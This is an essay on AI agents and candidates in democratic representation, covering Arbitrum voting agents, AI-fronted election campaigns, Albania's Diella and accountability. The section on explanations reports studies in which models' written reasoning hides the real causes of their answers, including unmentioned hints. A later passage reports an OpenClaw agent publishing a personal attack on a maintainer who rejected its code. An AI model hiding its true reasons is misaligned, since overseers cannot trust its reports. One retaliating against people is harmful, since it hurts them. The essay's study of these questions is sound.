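In September 2024, Arbitrum's DAO lent Event Horizon the voting power of 7 million tokens for a year to give people with few tokens a reason to vote. The project had hoped for thousands of voters but averaged 10 to 15 per proposal for six months. It then switched to AI agents and had more than 150 within about two weeks, each with the voting power of about 43,000 tokens. Users could preview their agent's vote and overrule it.

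Event Horizon argued that its mandate had always been to get more people heard, and that it made no difference whether a person or an AI agent cast the vote. L2BEAT, a member organisation that had voted for the original plan, disagreed in *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. It was open to AI agents, but said that the DAO had consented to human voters and had never approved agents, even though the users had consented to theirs.

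In mid-2025 the members voted to cut the loan to 100,000 tokens, which Event Horizon itself supported. In replies to *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, several said that a change this large needed fresh consent. Some also thought the project had achieved too little to justify so much power, so the vote was only partly about authorisation.

One member disliked the switch to agents but wanted to keep the full loan, because without those 7 million votes the DAO would struggle to reach its quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid decision. A quorum is supposed to show that enough members care about a decision. If agents supply the votes to meet it, the organisation can come to depend on them within months, and withdrawing consent then causes problems for everyone.

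Event Horizon had also offered to make its pool abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. That would have protected the DAO, but it would also have limited the agents to votes they were unlikely to decide.

Shreves writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that the project effectively ended when the loan expired around September 2025. It seems to have lasted a little longer, since Goverland records a vote in Event Horizon's pool on a proposal from October (229 in favour, 123 against, 32 abstaining). Event Horizon's posts don't report how often its agents voted as their owners would have, which is what a future trial most needs to measure.

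### Leaving a company and leaving a state

An investor who dislikes how a company uses proxies can sell her shares, and a token holder can sell her tokens, often within minutes, so staying is at least some sign that they accept the rules. A citizen who dislikes how her country uses proxies would have to find another country willing to admit her, and might have to leave her job, family and language behind. Her staying is almost no evidence that she accepts the rules. Evidence from funds and DAOs about how accurate proxies are, or how often people correct them, could still be useful to governments, but high take-up among investors and token holders wouldn't show that citizens consent to be governed this way.

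Political voting also differs from voting by shareholders and token holders, who usually have votes in proportion to their money and mostly risk what they invested. Citizens have equal votes, and a bad law can take away their freedom.

A state can make its use of proxies easy to end, even though it can't make it easy for people to leave the state. Shreves credits Arbitrum's one-year limit with forcing its members to decide consciously whether to renew. A town could first try proxies in votes that only advise the council, set a similar time limit, and let any resident drop her proxy at any time and vote for herself.

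## AI candidates and Albania's AI minister

A person who dislikes her AI proxy can drop it and cast her own vote, but she can't remove a mayor on her own. Since 2023, at least four campaigns have offered voters some form of AI office-holder, and in 2025 Albania's prime minister presented an AI system as a minister. In all five cases, a human held the legal powers or would have held them if the candidate had won.

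### Why AI candidates need a human stand-in

Election laws generally allow only people to run for office. In the United Kingdom, a candidate for parliament must be at least 18 and a citizen of Britain, Ireland or certain Commonwealth countries, and software has no citizenship. Campaigners get around such rules with a human stand-in, who runs for office and promises to carry out the AI system's decisions. A stand-in who wins takes the oath, casts votes and signs documents like any other politician.

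Voters can't enforce a stand-in's promise to follow an AI system. A stand-in who ignores the system from the first day keeps the seat until the next election, just like a politician who breaks a manifesto pledge. Making the promise binding may not be possible either. In 1947 the House of Commons resolved that its members should not make contracts with outside bodies that limit their freedom of action in Parliament, which is consistent with Burke's view that representatives should use their own judgment.

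Even a stand-in who keeps a promise to obey an AI system has a lot of power, because somebody has to choose the model, give it information and ask it questions. Suppose a mayor who has made this promise must decide whether to close a small library. He could ask whether the city should close an underused building to avoid a tax rise, or whether it should take away a poor neighbourhood's only library. If he dislikes the answer, he can ask again. To prevent this, a campaign would have to specify in advance which decisions go to the system and publish every question and answer.

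The earliest attempts never reached a ballot. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril describes a 2017 petition to let Alisa, a virtual assistant from the Russian company Yandex, run for president of Russia. Its organiser apparently never tried to register the candidacy. By early 2018, a team in New Zealand was promoting SAM, a chatbot it called "a representative for the future". The team promised that SAM would represent people's wishes truly and produce better policy for everyone. It didn't rule out running SAM for office, but the chatbot's social media accounts went quiet in March 2018, two years before the next general election.

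### Four candidates and the source of their policies

Andrew Gray, a lawyer, stood in the July 2023 parliamentary by-election in Selby and Ainsty, in northern England. He presented himself to the press as the first "AI-powered" candidate and planned to take his policies from constituents through Polis consultations. Legally, he was an ordinary candidate and was free to overrule the results of those consultations.

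His plan had a practical problem, because Polis is designed to find consensus and members of parliament mostly vote on bills that divide people. If his constituents had been split on a bill, Polis would have shown Gray the disagreement but not how to vote.

AI Steve, which ran in Brighton Pavilion at the 2024 general election, was an avatar of Steve Endacott, the head of the company that supplied the technology. Endacott himself would have sat in parliament. According to The Conversation, constituents would propose policies and vote on them through AI Steve, and Endacott would act on any that more than half supported.

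Endacott's rule counts only the people who take part. If 60 people voted on a proposal, 31 of them could instruct an MP who represents tens of thousands. Those 31 might be the people who care most about the issue, and Endacott would have had no way to know what everyone else thought. The Conversation's article raises a less serious objection, that Endacott could end up acting against the wishes of nearly half of those who voted. The same is true of any majority vote, including those in parliament.

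Victor Miller, a librarian, went further when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. Under his plan, his chatbot, the Virtual Integrated Citizen (VIC), would make the decisions and he would be its "humble meat avatar". GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election* reports that Wyoming's Secretary of State had "significant concerns" about VIC appearing on the ballot without Miller, because the ballot had to list real people's names. Miller stayed in the race as the human candidate.

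OpenAI then shut down VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Miller soon relaunched it on another version of OpenAI's technology, apparently without consequences. But the episode shows that if Miller had won, a company could have disabled the mayor's decision-maker at any time, and Cheyenne's voters would have had no say. A new version of the model could also have changed the city's policies overnight. Miller could have reduced both risks by running a model on the city's own computers.

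Gaitana IA appeared on ballots in Colombia on March 8, 2026, as a candidate for Indigenous seats in Congress. Latin America Reports' *‘Gaitana IA’* (2026) explains that two people ran under that name. Carlos Redondo Rincón, an engineer from the Senú people, ran for the Senate, and Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katio sociologist, ran for the House of Representatives. Colombia's electoral authority, the Registraduría, accepted the candidacy.

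Young members of a Senú community had developed the platform to digitise their way of reaching consensus, in which men, women and young people gather around tables to discuss subjects such as fishing or women's health. Citizens would propose and debate ideas online, and the software would organise what they wrote. A co-founder, Natalia Aase, said that it was not generative AI like ChatGPT and that humans led the project. Once users agreed on an initiative, the two people in Congress would "decide the direction of the proposed laws", so they promised less obedience than Miller did.

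Aase argued that the system would resist corruption because at least 100 people had to approve each decision, and nobody could manipulate that many people without knowing who they were. Anonymity would make the approvers harder to bribe, but it would also make it harder to check that they were 100 different people. The platform used a blockchain, which makes records difficult to alter but doesn't prevent one person from opening several accounts.

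| Candidate | Election | Source of decisions | Who could overrule them | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Gray | UK by-election, 2023 | Constituents, through Polis | Gray | 99 (0.3%) |
| AI Steve | UK general election, 2024 | A majority of the constituents who took part | Endacott | 179 (0.3%) |
| VIC | Mayoral primary in Cheyenne, 2024 | The AI system | Miller, or OpenAI by cutting off access | 327 (3%) |
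| Gaitana IA | Colombian Congress, 2026 | Users of the platform | The two human candidates | Under 3,000 (under 2% of votes for the Indigenous seat) |

### What the small votes show

None of these candidates came close to winning, even though their novelty brought them far more press coverage than an unknown candidate normally gets. Voters' lack of awareness therefore can't fully explain their losses.

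It's harder to tell whether the AI put people off. Gray had no major party behind him, and Endacott ran for a new party in a seat with a large Green majority. Candidates like these usually do badly. Under the British system, only the candidate with the most votes wins, so even people who liked the idea had a reason to vote for somebody with a chance. It would be more useful to compare each of them with a similar unknown candidate who didn't mention AI. Miller finished fourth of six, ahead of two rivals who made no promise about AI, which is weak evidence that relying on an AI system hurts a candidate no more than being obscure does.

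The votes are also weak evidence of whether people would accept decisions made by an AI. In three of the four campaigns, people would have made the policies and the software would have collected or organised their views. A landslide for Gray would mainly have shown support for online consultation. Only VIC's campaign tested support for letting an AI system govern by its own judgment, and some of its 327 voters may have been protesting or joking.

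### How Albania's chatbot became a "minister"

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians use most public services. It helped people find and obtain state documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian) runs both the portal and the assistant. Later versions could speak and had an animated figure in traditional Albanian dress.

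On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella to a meeting of his Socialist Party as a member of his new cabinet, responsible for public procurement. In public procurement, a government buys goods and services, usually by inviting companies to bid in a tender. Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

Albania did have a corruption problem. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) reports that Transparency International's index of perceived corruption ranks the country 91st of 182. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) noted that the mayor of Tirana, a close ally of Rama, was in jail on corruption charges and that a former deputy prime minister had fled the country. It also quoted a Facebook user who predicted that the stealing would continue and Diella would be blamed for it.

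A week after the announcement, Rama presented his programme to parliament and showed a video of Diella on the chamber's screens. The avatar told lawmakers, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, said in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) that the government had created a distraction. The opposition, which disputed the fairness of that year's election, ended up arguing about an avatar instead.

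### What the presidential decree says

The avatar's claim to be constitutional doesn't match the documents. On September 12, President Bajram Begaj signed the decree appointing Rama prime minister. Its second article gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'", according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Three days later, Begaj appointed the ministers, and Diella was not among them.

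The Albanian Government's account of the swearing-in ceremony is consistent with this. It lists Rama and 16 ministers, who swore on the constitution to carry out their duties responsibly. Diella appears only in the line about Rama, as the name of a virtual ministry that he is responsible for. In law, then, Albania has no AI minister, and the prime minister has an additional responsibility.

DW reports that Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way "no algorithm can be". Opposition parties called the decree unconstitutional because it put Prime Minister Edi Rama in charge of a virtual ministry. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that they were preparing a legal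 challenge.

In a statement carried by Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the president's office defended the decree on narrow grounds. It said the decree gave Prime Minister Rama a specific function, as the winning party had proposed, and that he met the constitution's requirements for office. This is a good answer to the objection that software can't be a minister, since on this reading nobody appointed any software. But it doesn't defend the title Rama kept using in public, or settle whether a president can create a ministry this way.

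The decree settles who is politically responsible for Diella, but not who would be liable for its mistakes. If the system wrongly disqualified a construction firm from a tender, the firm would want to know whether to sue AKSHI, the official who signed the decision or the company that supplied the model. Hazizaj found no Albanian law that settles this. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow the use of AI, but Brojka points out that the amendments don't specify which institution is liable when a system goes wrong.

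### The actor who sued

Diella has the face and voice of Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor with a career of almost 40 years. Bisha was watching the cabinet announcement at home with her family when she saw her likeness named a minister. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that she laughed at first. In the following months, strangers called her "Minister Diella", and she worried about what the avatar would say in parliament.

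According to her lawsuit, she signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use her image and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year, and nobody told her that the avatar would become a minister. She sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the company that helped produce the avatar, and asked for €1 million in damages. She also asked Tirana's Administrative Court to suspend the use of her likeness until it ruled. The government replied that her claim had no basis and that the court should decide.

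Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the case is mainly about personal data. Albanian law treats a person's face and voice as personal data, so using them for longer than agreed, or for another purpose, is a breach. If Bisha's description of the contract is right, the government went beyond the agreed purpose in September 2025 and needed a new agreement by December to keep using her likeness for any purpose.

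Her complaint also has a political side. An assistant that explains how to renew a document doesn't commit the actor to any opinion, but a minister speaks for the government, so giving an AI minister a real person's face makes that person appear to support whatever the government wants it to say. The government could easily avoid this by using an invented face and a synthetic voice.

### The investigation into the agency

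In December 2025, a special anti-corruption court ordered precautionary measures, including house arrest, against senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors suspected them of rigging tenders for digital infrastructure and services.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises findings from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of favouring a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, cash and bank accounts.

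The agency's director and deputy director face charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Two technology company owners also face charges, but as of August 2026 the investigation was still under way and prosecutors had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not cover Diella's development.

The allegations therefore don't show a fault in Diella's software, but they matter for the plan to use it against corruption, because the people who maintain a system can change its instructions, data and access to other databases. Albanians would have to trust AKSHI to run an AI evaluator honestly, and the charges against its leaders are a good reason to want somebody else to check.

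### Could an AI system make tenders honest?

The government argues that software has no bank account to pay a bribe into and no family to threaten. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama also told the United Nations in September 2026 that the aim was to make public services more accessible, procedures more transparent and the state more accountable. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, welcomed the goal of digitising procurement but noted that the extent of Diella's abilities was unknown.

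AI has sensible uses in procurement. The 2024 amendments allow it to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, automate part of the complaints process and monitor contracts. A procurement expert told Brojka that AI could replace vague judgments, such as whether a bid is "sufficient", with numerical scores, and give evaluators more specific questions to answer. Other countries already use AI to find suspicious tenders. Brazil's federal comptroller uses a system called Alice to look for signs of fraud, and Portugal's Court of Auditors uses AI because checking every contract by hand would take too many people.

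These systems help humans find corruption, whereas Rama originally promised to make it impossible. That is much harder, because scoring the bids is only one stage of a tender. Before the scoring, officials decide what to buy and write the specification. Afterwards, losing firms can appeal, and somebody has to check that the winner does the work.

Suppose an official wants a certain dealer to win an ambulance contract, so he writes a specification that only that dealer's model meets. An AI evaluator that applies the specification without bias will still award the dealer the contract. The alleged kidnapping shows how corruption can also happen after the scoring. An automated complaints system might make this worse if it restarted a tender as soon as a frightened bidder withdrew an appeal.

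Brojka warns that a model trained on past tenders to evaluate bids can learn the corruption in them. If one firm bribed its way to 40 of the last 50 road contracts, a model trained to recognise winning bids will tend to prefer bids that look like that firm's. Removing the tenders that led to convictions would help, but only with corruption that investigators have already discovered.

Kayser-Bril fears that an AI evaluator could be better for corrupt officials than the present system. Rigging a tender by hand requires several people to cooperate, and any of them might expose it. Someone with access to the software could favour a bidder by changing the code or the training data, and might leave no trace. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, which would be a good safeguard, but it hasn't fully explained how the system will oversee tenders.

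Auditors would need to come from outside AKSHI. In a simple audit, they would give the system the same bids with the companies' names removed or swapped and see whether the scores changed. They could also run it on old tenders that courts have found to be corrupt, to check whether it would have raised an alarm or picked the same winner.

At the United Nations, Rama seemed to accept much of the critics' argument about authority. "No machine carries democratic legitimacy", he said, adding that a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person must stand behind every decision that affects the public. This principle is sensible, but it weakens the original promise that Diella would prevent bribery by taking humans out of the decision. A named person who makes the final decision can still take a bribe.

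Albania could partly reconcile the two aims by publishing the system's scores and requiring the official to explain any departure from them in writing. The official could still be corrupt, but the corruption would be easier to notice. Albania wouldn't need to call the system a minister to do this.

### How much authority did these systems have?

There is no public evidence that Diella has ever awarded a contract or decided anything else as a minister. When DW examined it in October 2025, it was still answering simple questions on e-Albania. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told Shehu in February 2026 that nothing showed it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026, IntelliNews was still reporting that Diella would eventually work on tenders.

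Diella may never do that work. In May 2026, Brojka believed that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement, though the agency had not answered questions about it. Brojka concluded that the announcement about Diella was closer to public relations than to policy. European Western Balkans (2025) called the appointment an absurd piece of showmanship.

Diella has had more success as a symbol. In February 2026 it won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries. But on Pitkin's account, a symbol represents people only if they accept it, so Diella would need the acceptance of Albanians, not just a foreign jury. The opposition members who walked out of parliament clearly didn't accept it.

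Romania tried something similar but less ambitious in March 2023, when its government introduced Ion, an "AI councillor" that was supposed to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted. Ion had no power to make decisions, but it could have influenced them if ministers had relied on its summaries. Kayser-Bril writes that the prime minister's live conversation with Ion later turned out to have been staged, and that Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025.

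Albania's next project is also advisory. The government has announced 83 AI assistants for members of parliament. It calls them Diella's "children" and expects them to be working by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* explains that they would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed, draw on EU law and suggest responses during debates. Rama's party won 83 seats in 2025, the same as the number of assistants. If only its members get one, the state will be funding help in debates for one party and not its opponents.

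These assistants would have no vote or title, but they could affect what lawmakers know and say every day. The procurement system that AKSHI is reportedly buying could also have influence without holding office. If it scores bids and officials rarely depart from its scores, it will have more power over public money than Diella has had, even without an avatar, a speech to parliament or a mention in a presidential decree.

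## Who answers for an AI representative, and who controls it

If officials nearly always accept an AI system's scores, a firm that loses a contract will want somebody to answer for those scores. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", a person or body that judges the actor, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

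For Bovens, providing information counts as accountability only if consequences can follow, so a government isn't accountable just because it publishes everything its AI system does. Consulting the public beforehand doesn't count either, because accountability concerns what somebody has already done.

In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to an assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, according to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026). An AI representative could easily give every citizen reasons for every decision, but it is less clear that those reasons would be true.

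### Do a model's explanations give its real reasons?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text often leaves out what produced the answer. In one experiment the paper reviews, researchers traced the computations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

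In another experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Similarly, if an AI minister's files included a note that the prime minister's office likes a certain bidder, the system might choose that bidder and write two pages about delivery times without mentioning the note. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that such tests can exaggerate the problem, and both models are old. However, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that written reasoning has become a weaker guide to what the newest models are doing.

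There is also evidence that explanations are useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

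gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, so they contained information about how the models decide.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men. A legislature that relied on the stated principle would have wrongly expected the model to let the car continue again.

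Politicians hide their reasons too, and people often don't know the reasons for their own decisions. But investigators can rerun an AI system's decision thousands of times, changing one fact each time, which they can't do with a minister. Whoever judges an AI representative should therefore test its explanation this way.

### Who may judge it?

An AI office-holder's decisions would affect everyone under its authority, so it would need to answer to the same people and institutions as a human official, including the legislature, courts, auditors and voters. The rules should specify exactly who can demand an answer. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) points to the Magna Carta of 1215, under which any four of 25 elected barons could take a complaint to the king of England, and the barons could enforce the agreement with all their might.

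Lawmakers would find it difficult to question a model in parliament even if it could speak. If a lawmaker asked in June why it rejected a bid in March, the model would produce a new answer, perhaps from different information or after an update. Someone who understands the system would have to attend with the original records. Kun notes that accounts of AI accountability often leave out this debate stage and concentrate on requests for information.

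The person an AI proxy represents is the natural one to judge it, and she can question, correct or drop it. Her neighbours have no right to an explanation of its votes, just as they have no right to one for her own. But each user sees only their own proxy, so if a fault changed the votes of 2% of all proxies, hardly any user could detect the pattern. An electoral commission or similar body would therefore need the power to examine the proxies together.

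### Is switching it off like voting it out?

When voters remove a politician, they express a judgment and choose a replacement. The threat of removal also influences what politicians do before the election. Switching off an AI office-holder only removes it. If the prime minister or a technology company picks the next model, the public is rid of a bad representative but has no say over the new one.

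*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) lists purposes of sanctions, including deterring bad behaviour, satisfying people's sense of justice, taking a faulty system out of operation and correcting it. Correction could work well for AI systems. Kun treats updating the system as the final step of accountability, because the aim is to protect people in future. A developer can retrain a model after a bad decision and test whether it still makes the same error, whereas a politician who loses an election may learn nothing from it.

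Deterrence is harder because a model has no career to protect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring AI agents to hold money or insurance, which would pay for any damage and give them something to lose. This might work for an agent that trades shares, but the public would have to give an AI political representative interests of its own in order to threaten them. Sanctioned agents can also return as copies, so a government could dismiss an unpopular AI minister and bring back the same model with a new name and face.

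The people who appoint, run and supply the system therefore have to be the ones who face consequences for its errors. They have jobs and money to lose, so the threat gives them a reason to prevent errors.

Elections are an imperfect way to deter misconduct by human politicians too. A politician in a safe seat has little to fear from voters, and one about to retire has even less. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, accepts that politicians can be corrupt, dishonest and self-deceiving. But elected representatives have to compete for their constituents' approval, which in principle makes them equally accountable to every constituent. Publicity can also hurt politicians. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose reputation and career collapsed amid allegations of nepotism and corruption.

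Dropping an AI proxy resembles voting out a representative, because the person it represents decides when to drop it and what replaces it. But the votes it has already cast would normally still count, and the person can't get compensation for a bad law as they could for a faulty product.

### When nobody seems responsible

When a car crashes, the driver is usually responsible if the car worked properly, and the manufacturer may be responsible if the brakes failed. Responsibility is harder to assign when an autonomous AI agent causes harm, because its operator didn't choose the harmful action and its developer may know nothing about how people are using it. This can create a responsibility gap, where no human seems responsible for the harm.

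In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that they think can make accountability impossible. For example, so many teams and companies may share the work that each can blame another, or an official may be formally responsible for a system they have no power to change. One interviewee pointed out that an algorithm cannot be jailed.

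Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of these conditions in the case of OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent. One OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent.

The most practical reply is that the law can assign responsibility in advance. An agent on the internet may have no known owner, but an AI office-holder has power only because somebody gave it. The state can refuse to give power to any system without a named human responsible for it, and even Albania's decree makes the prime minister responsible for Diella. This is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' argument, since they accept that changing the arrangement itself can make accountability possible.

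The person named as responsible for an AI representative must have real control over it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that public bodies should assign all responsibility to humans who have both discretion and a reason to fear punishment. Someone who fears punishment but has no discretion is a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

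An invented error shows how this could work. A city uses an AI system to check bids for a school bus contract. The cheapest bidder, at €1.85 million, attaches an insurance certificate that is valid until 05/11/2027, meaning 5 November. The system reads this as May 11 and rejects the bid, because the contract starts in September 2027. The city hires the next bidder for €2 million. Four parties had a part in the error:

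- An official approved the rejection, but she had 60 to approve that afternoon and saw only the system's summaries.
- The head of procurement had decided that one official could approve 60 rejections in an afternoon.
- A contractor had set up the system and tested it, but didn't test it again when the underlying model changed.
- The model's developer had released the new version, which misread a date that the old one read correctly. It had never promised that the model could check insurance certificates.

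Each can blame somebody else, but the law can still help the firm by making the city liable whoever was at fault, much as employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes. The firm would then need to prove only the error and its loss. The city could claim money from the contractor if their agreement required new tests after every update. The head of procurement, who had the most control over the approval process, would have to defend it to the city council, since blaming the official who signed would be easiest but least useful.

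The reply is weaker when the mistake is harder to find or prove. If the rejection letter says only that the bid "did not meet the requirements", the firm may never discover the mistake. If the system had instead scored the bid slightly too low for quality, a mistake would be hard to prove. Assigning responsibility therefore works only if the city also gives reasons specific enough to challenge.

Errors by AI proxies are hard to put right, because a lost vote has no obvious monetary value and a bad law mostly affects people other than the voter whose proxy made the error. The law could treat a faulty proxy like a faulty voting machine. The authority that approved the proxy would have to investigate and, if the errors could have changed the result, hold the vote again.

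### The designers as kingmakers

In Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), the philosopher Ted Lechterman considers a version of Hidalgo's augmented democracy in which citizens' agents negotiate laws with each other. Lechterman argues that "the de facto kingmakers would be the experts who design the algorithms". Voting is probably the only legitimate way to give these experts such power, so citizens might end up replacing one form of representation with another.

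The designers of an AI proxy choose what it asks the person it represents, how it summarises a bill and what it does when her view is unclear. Without a clear view to follow, the proxy may fall back on its model's default political leanings. The designers also choose how the proxy argues, which can affect how much influence she has over a group.

The designers of an AI office-holder have to turn political aims into numbers, a step that Rymon considers open to manipulation. Suppose a government wants "value for money" in its contracts, and two firms bid:

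| Bid | Price score | Quality score | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 60 | 81 | 69 |
| Firm B | 70 | 85 | 74.5 | 80.5 |

Whoever sets the weights for the scoring criteria decides which firm wins, even if the system scores each bid perfectly. Elected politicians should set those weights in public, before anyone bids.

Unelected people also have power in human politics. Donors pay for campaigns, party officials choose candidates, and someone has to word the question in a referendum. Lechterman's argument therefore doesn't show that AI representatives would be worse than human ones, only that they wouldn't remove intermediaries.

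AI could concentrate power more than political donors do, though. Different donors often support opposing candidates, and many countries require parties to disclose large donations. One company's model could run the proxies of people on every side, under instructions the company keeps secret. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that dominant providers can set the terms for everyone who builds on their models.

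### Why many proxies could make the same mistake

A large group can reach a good decision even if its members often make mistakes, as long as their mistakes are independent and cancel out. But AI proxies that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. For example, if the model misreads a two-year rent cap as permanent, every proxy could misjudge the bill, however accurately it captures the views of the person it represents.

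Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, studied this problem with AI agents that bet on the answers to factual questions. They estimated how many independent forecasters a group of agents was worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For ten agents on the same model, ρ was 0.70, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By this formula, a million such agents would also be equivalent to about 1.4. Groups of 40 were no more accurate than groups of five, and neither clearly beat a single agent. Mixing two families of models raised the equivalent number of independent forecasters to a little over 2.

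Part of the correlation came from training models to produce the answers people prefer, which raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models. Training that makes a model pleasant to use may therefore make a population of proxies less diverse.

The models were small and old, and the agents had no information about different principals. Real proxies would disagree more often because they would represent different people. They would probably share errors mainly about what a bill says or would do, since these facts are the same for everyone.

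Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 questions about real events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

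Random choice may be too low a baseline for judging how much models agree. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects. Some questions are hard for everyone, and some wrong answers are especially tempting, so even models developed separately would share some errors. That matters for explaining why models agree, but a shared error can swing a vote whatever its cause.

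People make shared errors too, especially when they follow the same party or newspaper. Human forecasters who try hard to be accurate are probably more independent than ordinary voters, so Spiro's comparison may be too favourable to humans. But voters can at least hear their neighbours argue about the rent cap and realise they have misunderstood it.

### What an update could do to millions of votes

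A provider can change a model after people have authorised their proxies. Suppose 10 million citizens use proxies, and 4 million of these run on one company's model. A bill would pass by 5.1 million votes to 4.9 million. The company then releases an update that switches 3% of its proxies, or 120,000 votes, from yes to no. The bill now fails by 5.02 million to 4.98 million, although no citizen has changed their mind.

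This could happen without anyone intending it, for example if the company only wanted the model to write better computer code. The new version could also be more accurate, in which case the old one would have passed a bill that most people opposed. But nobody would know which result was right without asking the people themselves.

A human representative who changes position usually affects one vote, and journalists can ask why. Parties can change many votes at once, but they normally do so in public.

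An electoral authority could require providers to keep the same version of a model for a fixed period, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. Before an update, the authority could run the old and new versions on a sample of past votes and publish how many votes would differ. Anyone whose proxy would have voted differently could then choose which vote was right. These rules would make updates slower and more expensive, but that seems reasonable for software that votes on people's behalf.

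### Which remedies would help?

Letting people choose between providers protects them from a company that raises its prices, changes its rules or deliberately favours one side. It only partly protects them from errors that providers share. For choice to work, people must also be able to take their records with them. If a proxy has spent five years learning someone's views and she can't transfer what it has learned, changing provider is hard.

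Open code and published parameters would let the authority keep its own copy of a model, which the developer couldn't withdraw or change. Outsiders could also reproduce the model's decisions, though they still couldn't tell from the parameters why it voted as it did.

A publicly owned model would reduce dependence on companies but could increase dependence on the government. Few opposition supporters would want the ruling party to control the software that votes for them. Corruption is also a risk, as the charges at the agency that runs Diella suggest. An independent electoral commission or a cooperative whose members elect its board would be a safer owner. Both would have to hire the companies they were trying to replace unless they had enough money and expertise to run the model themselves.

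Audits are useful under any of these arrangements. Kun describes how researchers have tested landlords for discrimination by sending pairs of people who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity. Auditors could test proxies in the same way, by changing one fact about a voter. They should also test the proxies' security, since Gudiño-Rosero has shown that AI-mediated deliberation can be manipulated through its inputs.

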